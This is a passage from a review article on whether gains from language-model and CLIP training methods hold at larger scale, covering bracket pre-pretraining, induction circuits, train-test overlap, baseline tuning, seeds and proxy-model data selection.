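| Coverage: the training data came to include material like the test | Scores rise on tests that the data cover, but not on others | Remove that material and retrain |
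| Redundancy: larger models learn unaided what the method supplies | The gain shrinks and may reverse | Check whether the gain ends when the baseline learns the same thing |
| Fixed multiplier: the network learns a fixed factor more from each example | The data-efficiency gain stays constant | Measure the gain as a multiple at several scales |
| Changed mechanism: the network comes to work out its answers differently | The gain can grow or extend to new tasks | Transplant the mechanism into an ordinary network, and delete it from the improved one |
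| Faulty comparison: the baseline was badly tuned, or the result was luck | No dependable pattern | Tune both methods equally and repeat with several seeds |

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods built on human knowledge of a problem help at first, but become redundant as compute grows and simpler, more general methods overtake them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the same may happen to data filters, whose benefit reversed in their larger networks. But Sutton was generalising from history, and he gave no way to predict the scale at which a particular method will stop helping.

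More than one explanation can be true of the same gain. For example, a method might give a network a useful mechanism early in training, then become redundant when the baseline develops the same mechanism later.

### Training on brackets before text

Researchers have tested several of these explanations on pre-pretraining, in which the artificial data usually consist of strings of brackets. In a nested string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. English has a similar structure. In "The keys that the man lost are here", the clause "that the man lost" separates "keys" from its verb, "are". A network that has learned to match brackets might therefore learn grammar more easily.

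*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) proposed this explanation, which later papers call a grammatical prior. Its best results came from training first on sequences of brackets in which pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. A 1-billion-parameter network trained first on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, brackets included, to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1.63 billion, a data-efficiency gain of about 1.5 times.

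They also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the network had trained on English, it predicted text and judged grammar better with only those heads than with a random half. The network was therefore still using what it had learned from brackets, but this doesn't show that the heads were handling grammar.

### The gain at up to 7 billion parameters

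These experiments used at most 1 billion parameters and under 2 billion tokens. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained networks on about 1 billion tokens of brackets, then on 21 billion tokens from one of four data mixtures, ranging from pure web text to blends with code, mathematics and academic papers. As a control, they trained other networks on ordinary text from the same mixture instead of the brackets.

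The table shows the change in average score on ten benchmarks, compared with networks that had no first stage. Each figure is an average over the four mixtures.

| Parameters | Brackets first (points) | Ordinary text first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

The control shows that the extra training steps alone did not produce the gain, but the gain depended on the mixture. On OLMo3, which contains the most academic text, starting with brackets lowered the score by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and made no difference at 3 billion.

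Code and mathematics have their own nested structure, so a mixture rich in them might make the brackets redundant. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the Marin mixture from 1.3 to 17 percent. The gain at 3 billion parameters was 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 before. When they removed all the web text, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. The brackets may have been redundant in that mixture, or the network may have been trained on too little English for the English benchmarks to show a gain.

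They then trained 3-billion-parameter networks on 100 billion tokens and 7-billion-parameter networks on 75.5 billion. The networks that had started with brackets were ahead in all 14 comparisons. At 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, their lead was 1.6 points on C4, which is pure web text, and 1.2 points on Marin. At 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.6 points.

### Is the multiplier fixed?

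A steady lead in points, like a steady difference in loss, does not imply a fixed multiplier. On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter network that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The reported saving of at least 21 billion tokens comes from this comparison.

The following table estimates the data-efficiency gain at three points in training, using linear interpolation between the baseline's published scores. It leaves out the end of each run, when a falling learning rate raises the scores.

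| Training tokens | 3 billion parameters, C4 | 3 billion parameters, Marin | 7 billion parameters, Marin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 42 billion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 63 billion | 1.2 | over 1.3 | no estimate |

On C4 the gain seems to shrink as training continues, while on Marin it shows no clear trend. The gain is smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. But these figures come from single runs and are too rough to show yet whether the multiplier is fixed or slowly fading. A change of half a point in one score would put the last C4 figure anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3.

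### Grammar or retrieval?

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether brackets taught the networks grammar by using BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They called an improvement stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints. Of the 12 combinations of network size and mixture, 10 improved stably on the ten benchmarks, but only one improved stably in grammar. In the main 3-billion-parameter run on Marin, the benchmark average rose by 1.9 points while the grammar score fell by 0.3.

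Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that training on brackets teaches models long-range retrieval, the ability to find something specific much earlier in the text. They measured loss on passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. Training on brackets first reduced this loss in all 12 combinations, and the reduction was stable in seven of them.

Other artificial tasks support their proposal. One used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. It involves no grammar, but it raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters, almost as much as brackets did. Another task, removing repeated symbols from a sequence, lowered the average by 7.2 points. Predicting brackets or automata requires a network to look up a particular earlier position, whereas removing repeats only requires it to know whether a symbol has already appeared.

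Retrieval fits these results better than grammar does, but the evidence has several gaps:

- The retrieval score covers the whole passage and not just the second list, so a network that had become better at English in general would also improve.
- On OLMo3 at 3 billion parameters, the retrieval score improved but the benchmark average did not.
- When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the main Marin experiment with two more seeds, one run gained 1.9 points on the benchmarks while its retrieval score got slightly worse.
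- Hu and colleagues had also tried strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123. Predicting the second half requires looking up exact earlier positions, yet training on these strings first made the network worse at predicting English.

### Transplanting a circuit

Moving a mechanism between networks gives stronger evidence about it. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset* with an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. In "a b c a b", an early head marks "c" as having followed "b", and a later head uses that mark to find and copy "c" when "b" appears again.

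They trained networks with 127 million parameters in two stages. The first stage used brackets, natural language, or English with each word replaced by its part of speech. They then reset the parameters that represent tokens and trained every network on English. After 10 million words in the second stage, networks that had started with English had a loss about 0.60 lower than the baseline. The reduction was 0.43 for German, 0.46 for Turkish, 0.22 for parts of speech and 0.12 for brackets.

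Most of the benefit of training on English came from the induction circuit. Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer and six heads that form the circuit into an otherwise random network, then trained it on 30 million words. This network got 79 percent of the full benefit, compared with 37 percent for one with the same first layer and six random heads. Resetting the circuit in the English-trained network left only 6 percent of the benefit.

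The copied parameters might also have contained some knowledge of English. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand, using a few measurements of the English-trained network but none of its parameters. After training on 30 million words, the network with the hand-built circuit had a loss of 4.26, the same as one that had started with English, compared with 4.48 for the baseline.

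Most of this benefit disappeared between about 15 million and 30 million words of a 100-million-word run, as the baseline formed its own induction circuit. The baseline needed more training to catch up, but no extra parameters. Redundancy therefore explains why the gain faded, even though the method had changed the network's mechanism. When training was extended to 300 million words, though, the best network that had started with brackets was ahead of the best one that had started with English.

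Brackets did not produce an induction circuit in these networks. They lowered loss by about 0.05, and this benefit lasted until the end of the 100-million-word run, but it is still unexplained. The benefit that faded was larger, and its mechanism is known.

Results with cellular automata make it harder to identify a common mechanism. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a network trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that match earlier patterns as a random network. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found similar gains from automata and brackets at 3 billion parameters. The two tasks may help in different ways, or these heads may stop mattering once every network has them. The experiments used different networks, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

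### Other languages and random seeds

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, August 2026) raises the possibility that luck explains some of the gains from bracket data. Its experiments trained networks in six languages, with two tokenisers, four kinds of bracket data and three seeds. The table counts the results for the smallest networks. A combination of language, tokeniser and bracket data is classed as a consistent gain or loss only if all three seeds agreed.

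| Language | Combinations tested | Consistent gain | Mixed | Consistent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish | 40 | 13 | 21 | 6 |

In more than half of the combinations outside English, the seed determined whether brackets helped or hurt. Results also varied with the tokeniser. Across all six languages, 15 of 24 combinations gave a consistent gain with the Llama 3 tokeniser, but only 5 of 24 did with the Gemma 3 tokeniser. Gemma's tokeniser splits the numbers that represent the brackets into digits, so the two groups of networks trained on different sequences.

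Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested the grammar explanation's prediction that training on crossing brackets should help more in languages where the links between related words cross more often. They found no stable correlation between the two.

These results don't contradict those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who trained mainly on English data. Riazhskykh and colleagues also found mostly gains in English. The largest networks in the six-language study had under 1 billion parameters and trained on about 655 million tokens in small batches. Larger batches make training less noisy and might produce more consistent results. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their main 3-billion-parameter experiment on Marin with three seeds and got gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. They ran every other combination only once, so the failure on OLMo3 could be partly chance.

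A weak baseline is another possible explanation. Fittschen and colleagues cite Stern and colleagues (2026), who found that pre-pretraining did no better than spending the same compute on natural language. Adding it to normal training helped only with small amounts of text, and the benefit depended on the baseline's initial random parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues' control accounts for the extra compute, but not for a poor choice of initial parameters. They also used the same learning rate for models from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

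### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

Coverage probably doesn't explain the bracket results, because strings of brackets look nothing like the benchmark questions. It is much more likely to explain CLIP's effective robustness, which came mainly from its varied training images. CLIP might recognise sketches because it trained on similar ones.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with about 200 million web images from LAION and added the ImageNet training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph, then removed every web image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. They measured similarity with another CLIP model. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

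| Test | Images removed | Accuracy before (percent) | Accuracy after (percent) | Share of accuracy kept (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 | 89 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 | 95 |

An ordinary ImageNet model that matched the retrained CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14 percent on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore concluded that CLIP's performance did not come mainly from close similarity between training and test images.

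Their method left many drawings in the training set because it removed only those that closely resembled a test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that after near matches for six tests were removed, at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions. They trained a classifier to separate these from photographs and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

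| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (percent) | Accuracy on renditions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training set contained none. On most rendition tests, it scored about 40 percent as high as a network trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap.

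The two experiments are compatible, because near copies of the test images explain little of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, while other renditions in the training set explain more than half of it. An experiment that removes only near copies can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of coverage. Photographs helped somewhat, since networks trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But if coverage is the main cause, CLIP's results on sketches are a poor guide to how a larger version would handle a kind of image missing from its training data.

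### What a mechanism adds to a trend

A fitted trend describes how a gain changed over the scales tested. A confirmed mechanism can also show what would end the gain. Fittschen and colleagues' results after 10 million words strongly favoured starting with English rather than brackets. Someone who knew about the induction circuit would have had a specific reason to doubt that this lead would last, because ordinary networks eventually form the same circuit. They could then have tested whether the gain ended when the circuit appeared in the baseline.

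Knowing the mechanism can also lead to a better method. Fittschen and colleagues replaced the entire first stage of training with a circuit built by hand. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used artificial data designed to encourage induction heads, which formed sooner as a result in networks of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Data chosen using the smallest network worked better on the largest than data chosen using the largest network itself. Findings about a mechanism in a small model can therefore apply to one more than ten times larger, although all these networks are tiny by commercial standards.

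A feature that accompanies a gain may not cause it, so a proposed mechanism has to be confirmed by intervention. Crabbé and colleagues found that in many robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers in the image network's output are far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models they examined had this feature, and it faded along with robustness during fine-tuning. But it could be a by-product of training on varied images. Changing the feature directly and measuring robustness again would help show whether it contributes to robustness.

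A trend can also hold when nobody knows its cause. The gain from brackets was still present at 3 billion parameters even though the grammatical explanation for it had failed. Similarly, developers can use Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to plan training runs without agreeing on why loss follows a power law. Each successful test at a larger scale is evidence that the cause, whatever it is, still operates there.

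At 7 billion parameters, the gain from brackets was about half that at 3 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be due to shorter training. The larger network had trained on about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one, and its gain from brackets was largest at the end of training. If short training is the cause, the gain should recover as training continues. If larger networks can learn without brackets what smaller ones learn from them, the gain should stay small and shrink further in even larger networks. Training the 7-billion-parameter networks on about 230 billion tokens would match the smaller networks' 33 tokens per parameter and help show which explanation is right.

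## What a finding must show to generalise

A finding generalises if it states the range it covers and whether the gain is constant, growing, shrinking or reversing over that range, and if it makes a prediction that could fail but survives a test. One such prediction would be that a method's data-efficiency gain over a tuned baseline stays at 3 from 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens. A gain of 1.5 at 1 trillion tokens would refute it. The claim that a gain "persists at scale" cannot be refuted, because it specifies neither the scale nor the size of the gain.

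Replicating a result at one model size does not show that it generalises to others. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on a mixture of 80 percent specialised text and 20 percent general web text. They had only 100 million tokens of specialised text and varied how many times each model went through it. On mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 passes gave a loss 0.10 lower at 80 million and 0.52 lower at 520 million. Six more pairs of runs at 520 million closely replicated the result, with a difference of 0.51. More runs at 50 million might also have replicated the advantage of 16 passes, even though 16 was the wrong choice at 520 million.

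A formula's good fit to completed training runs does not show that it will generalise. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that calling something a scaling law usually implies that results from proxy models, the small models that researchers train in place of a large one, hold at larger scale, which experiments on proxy models alone cannot confirm. Some such forecasts have succeeded, including one the paper cites in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Forecasts fail more often when the training recipe changes as well as the scale.

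### Tuning at every scale

A poorly tuned baseline can make a tiny gain look large. In the Muon comparison, tuning the baseline reduced the gain from 1.52-fold to 1.03-fold. Lourie and colleagues found that this error is especially likely with small models.

At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best, then tested the fitted scaling law on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, no law appeared, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98 percent, but the law was recognisable without it.

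Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one that close at the smaller size, and a 73 percent chance at the larger. Even that combination may be far from the best, since 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 in loss per token, which is several times Muon's lead over AdamW in the comparisons above.

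Poor tuning can also create a false trend, like the shrinking gain in the untuned Muon comparison. If a new method is less sensitive to bad settings than the baseline, its lead will be largest in the smallest models.

Thorough tuning is practical for small models. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

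### Where to put the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on whether a Transformer should normalise after each block, as the original did (post-norm), or before it (pre-norm), a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. They trained 384 pre-norm networks and 1,151 post-norm networks at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. By their figures, all 1,535 runs took about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters.

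Before comparing the two designs, one study checked whether its search had found the best settings, whether larger models were easier to tune, and whether equal loss still meant equal benchmark scores. It also fitted a scaling law to the two smaller sizes and tested it on the largest. Post-norm networks were consistently harder to tune, and even at 134 million parameters many of their runs clustered around a poor loss.

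Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the tested range. Beyond that range, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design was assumed to have its own loss floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two were assumed to share one.

Estimates of the floor are unreliable, so Lourie and colleagues warn against choosing a design only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss. They trust the comparison most at the sizes they trained, and they prefer pre-norm partly because a theoretically better design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it.

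The researchers knew the accepted answer beforehand, so this is weaker evidence for their approach than correctly predicting the answer to an open question would be. The approach also requires the training data to stay the same.

### Choosing data with small models

Developers often use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in a small model also did so at a billion parameters.

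Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better collection in about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs, leaving about 60 wrong. Guessing would be right half the time. A developer who made three independent choices this way would get all three right only about half the time.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several model sizes, and none was better for choosing between training datasets than ranking them at a single size with the same compute. Fitting should help, because the datasets' curves often crossed, and a ranking at one size cannot show that one dataset will later overtake another. Errors in extrapolation may have cancelled this advantage.

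Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise DataDecide and similar work for using the same training settings on every data collection. Developers tune a large model's settings to its data, so a fair test should compare collections at their own best settings. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one collection, one with more duplicates removed than the other. The version with fewer duplicates removed did better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

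They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss is roughly:

−η × g + (η²/2) × h

Here g measures how well the training data point the model towards a lower test loss, and h measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose collection A has g = 3 and h = 8, and collection B has g = 2 and h = 2. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.26 and B by 0.19. At η = 0.5, A lowers it by 0.50 and B by 0.75. At a very low learning rate, the h term almost vanishes, so the comparison depends almost entirely on g.

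Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual learning rate. They ranked 23 data collections with small models and compared the order with that of a larger model tuned separately for each collection. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. But their largest models had about a billion parameters, and all their runs made a single pass over the data. A model trained this slowly is also far from its best loss, so the method can rank collections but can't measure a gain as a multiple.

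### Sizes and seeds

Showing a trend requires at least three model sizes, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. The sizes should also be far apart. Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced sizes to be more informative than many close together.

Training with several random seeds makes it less likely that luck is mistaken for a gain. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some collections, even at a billion parameters. With that much noise, a method that truly adds 2 points would look worse than the baseline in 24 percent of comparisons between single runs. Averaging three runs of each method would reduce this to 11 percent.

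### A forecast fixed before the larger run

After seeing a result, a researcher can usually find a formula, a benchmark or a subset of runs that would have predicted it. Fixing the forecast in advance prevents this. Wang and Kanamori did so for biomedical papers from PubMed and for court decisions. They trained models of 35 million, 50 million and 80 million parameters with seven numbers of passes, from 4 to 48. For each number of passes, they measured how far the loss was above the best and extended the trend to larger models. Before training each larger model, they fixed a shortlist of three numbers of passes.

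| Text | Parameters | Shortlist of passes | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 200 million | 8, 12, 16 | 12 |
| Court decisions | 200 million | 12, 16, 24 | 12 |
| PubMed | 520 million | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |
| Court decisions | 520 million | 8, 12, 16 | 12 |

All four shortlists included the best number. Four independent random shortlists would all include it only about 3 percent of the time, but these four were not fully independent because they relied on the same small models. Reusing the best number from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss at 520 million parameters by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on court decisions.

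Forecasts of a single best number of passes were less reliable than shortlists. A formula that Wang and Kanamori fixed before the 200-million-parameter runs predicted that 8 passes would be best for PubMed, but using 8 raised the loss by 0.04. On the mathematical and scientific text, the same kind of formula predicted 4 passes at 520 million parameters, but 8 were better. The successful shortlists support forecasts over a 6.5-fold increase in model size, but not over the much larger step to a commercial model.

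### Both sides of a new ability

A new ability can change how much a method helps, so a claim about models with and without that ability needs measurements from both. König and colleagues point out that proxy models below the threshold for an emergent ability cannot show it at all.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) shows that the correlation between models' benchmark scores after pretraining and their scores after later training on example answers can change with model size. On Winogrande, it was −0.31 at 240 million parameters and 0.32 at 1 billion, so at the smaller size, models that scored better after pretraining tended to score worse after the later training. Small models score close to chance on Winogrande, so the negative correlation may be mostly noise, but a researcher who relied on it would still have made the wrong choice. On HellaSwag, the correlation was 0.99 at both sizes.

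A more sensitive score can sometimes show progress before a model can do a task. The small models in DataDecide were too weak at programming for their scores on two coding benchmarks to show which training datasets were better. But the probability they assigned to correct programs predicted the better dataset about 80 percent of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, the probability assigned to correct answers did little better than guessing.

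### Comparing the test with the training data

Researchers who claim that a model generalises to unfamiliar inputs need to check what it trained on. Otherwise, they may credit a method with an improvement that came from similar training examples. Removing near copies of the test images is not enough, as the experiments on CLIP and renditions showed.

Comparisons between published models are especially likely to confuse the effects of architecture and training data. According to König and colleagues, developers of newer models have increasingly chosen training data that resemble benchmark tasks. Newer models also tend to have newer architectures, so improvements caused by the data may be attributed to the architecture.

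When two methods use different training data, measuring effective robustness also requires an in-distribution test for each training set, as the comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models showed. Shi and colleagues found the same with models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adding a second in-distribution test reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one shifted test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The method takes a lot of work with many training sets, because each one needs its own test and more models to fit the baseline.

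### Isolating the cause

A method often changes several things at once, and a gain may come from a change its developers did not intend. A control should keep everything the same except the claimed cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, used ordinary text in place of brackets as a control.

An experiment that takes less compute than the one it replaces can measure a different effect. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To estimate how much private text a model would reveal after seeing it once in pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text for several passes. Models memorise more of a text when it is repeated, and they tend to forget text they saw only once early in pretraining. The experiment therefore overestimates the leak, even if the model is large and the measurement is accurate.

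### Three results against the conditions

The table grades three results from earlier sections. "Not claimed" means that the researchers made no claim about robustness that would need the check.

| Condition | Ensembling at 200 million tokens | Web filtering | Pre-pretraining on brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated range, form and prediction | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Baselines tuned at every scale | Yes | Partly | No |
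| Three scales and several seeds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Forecast fixed before a larger run | Partly | No | Partly |
| Both sides of a new ability | No | No | Partly |
| Tests checked against training data | Not claimed | Partly | Not claimed |
| Several reference tests | Not claimed | Partly | Not claimed |
| Control for the claimed cause | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Ensembling has the best-tuned comparison. Kim and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay of their regularised networks until no single change helped, and also tuned the baseline at each size. They predicted a constant gain but did not say how far it would extend. They ran their checks with several seeds and with larger networks only at 200 million tokens, and the gain beyond 1.6 billion tokens is still a forecast.

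Mohri and colleagues make the clearest prediction, that unfiltered text will overtake filtered text at about 10^30 operations, but nobody can test it for years. They could have tested the trend sooner by fitting it to the smaller samples and predicting the crossing point for 10 billion tokens, but they fitted it to all the samples. They tuned weight decay and training length but set the learning rate by model size alone. Small changes in learning rate can reverse a ranking of data sets, so some crossing points may be wrong.

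The researchers judged overlap with the benchmarks unlikely because their samples were small, but they did not check for it. Their three test collections favoured the filters, which strengthens the result, but the role of text in other languages is still unclear.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the largest experiments of the three groups, but they did not tune the baseline separately at each size. Better tuning could remove a gain of one or two benchmark points. They chose 3 billion parameters partly because an earlier study reported that models begin to learn more complex facts and structures near that size, but they did not measure the gain separately in models with and without those abilities.

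The larger test had no numerical forecast of its own, but an earlier claim by Hu and colleagues, based on models of up to 1 billion parameters, served as a forecast, and the gain held. A control rules out the extra training steps as the cause of the gain, but the explanation based on retrieval is still unconfirmed.

Some failures matter more than others, so the number of conditions a result meets is a poor measure of its strength. Poor tuning could eliminate the gain from brackets, but it would be less likely to overturn the finding on filters, because raw text overtook all five filters in networks of several sizes.

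### What smaller studies can establish

One objection is that only the largest AI companies could meet this standard. The costs are certainly high. DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, even though its largest models had only a billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not afford further runs to find out why brackets failed to help on one of their data mixtures. Claims about very large models also need to be tested at that size.

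However, the compute needed depends on how broad the claim is. Wang and Kanamori worked at a university, and they didn't need a larger run because their claim only covered models of up to 520 million parameters. Their method is also meant to save compute. They estimate that using the small models to choose a shortlist and training only those candidates at 520 million parameters would take 66 percent less compute than training all seven. They trained all seven only to check the method.

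Even the largest companies can rarely afford to repeat their largest run with several seeds. Small studies can run the hundreds of trials that good tuning requires. They can also isolate a mechanism, as Fittschen and colleagues did with their hand-built circuit, and refute a claim said to hold at every scale.

Small groups can also publish forecasts and models for others to test. Magnusson and colleagues released more than 30,000 checkpoints, so anyone with a new forecasting method can try it without training the models again. Analysing published large models takes even fewer resources. However, König and colleagues warn that few large models have full documentation, and that those models differ in many ways at once.

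A small study cannot establish that its gain will hold in a commercial model, but it can give a company a precise forecast to test in its next large run. If the forecast concerns only the final loss, one run is enough to test it. Measuring the gain would also require a baseline of known performance at that scale, which may mean training a second large model.
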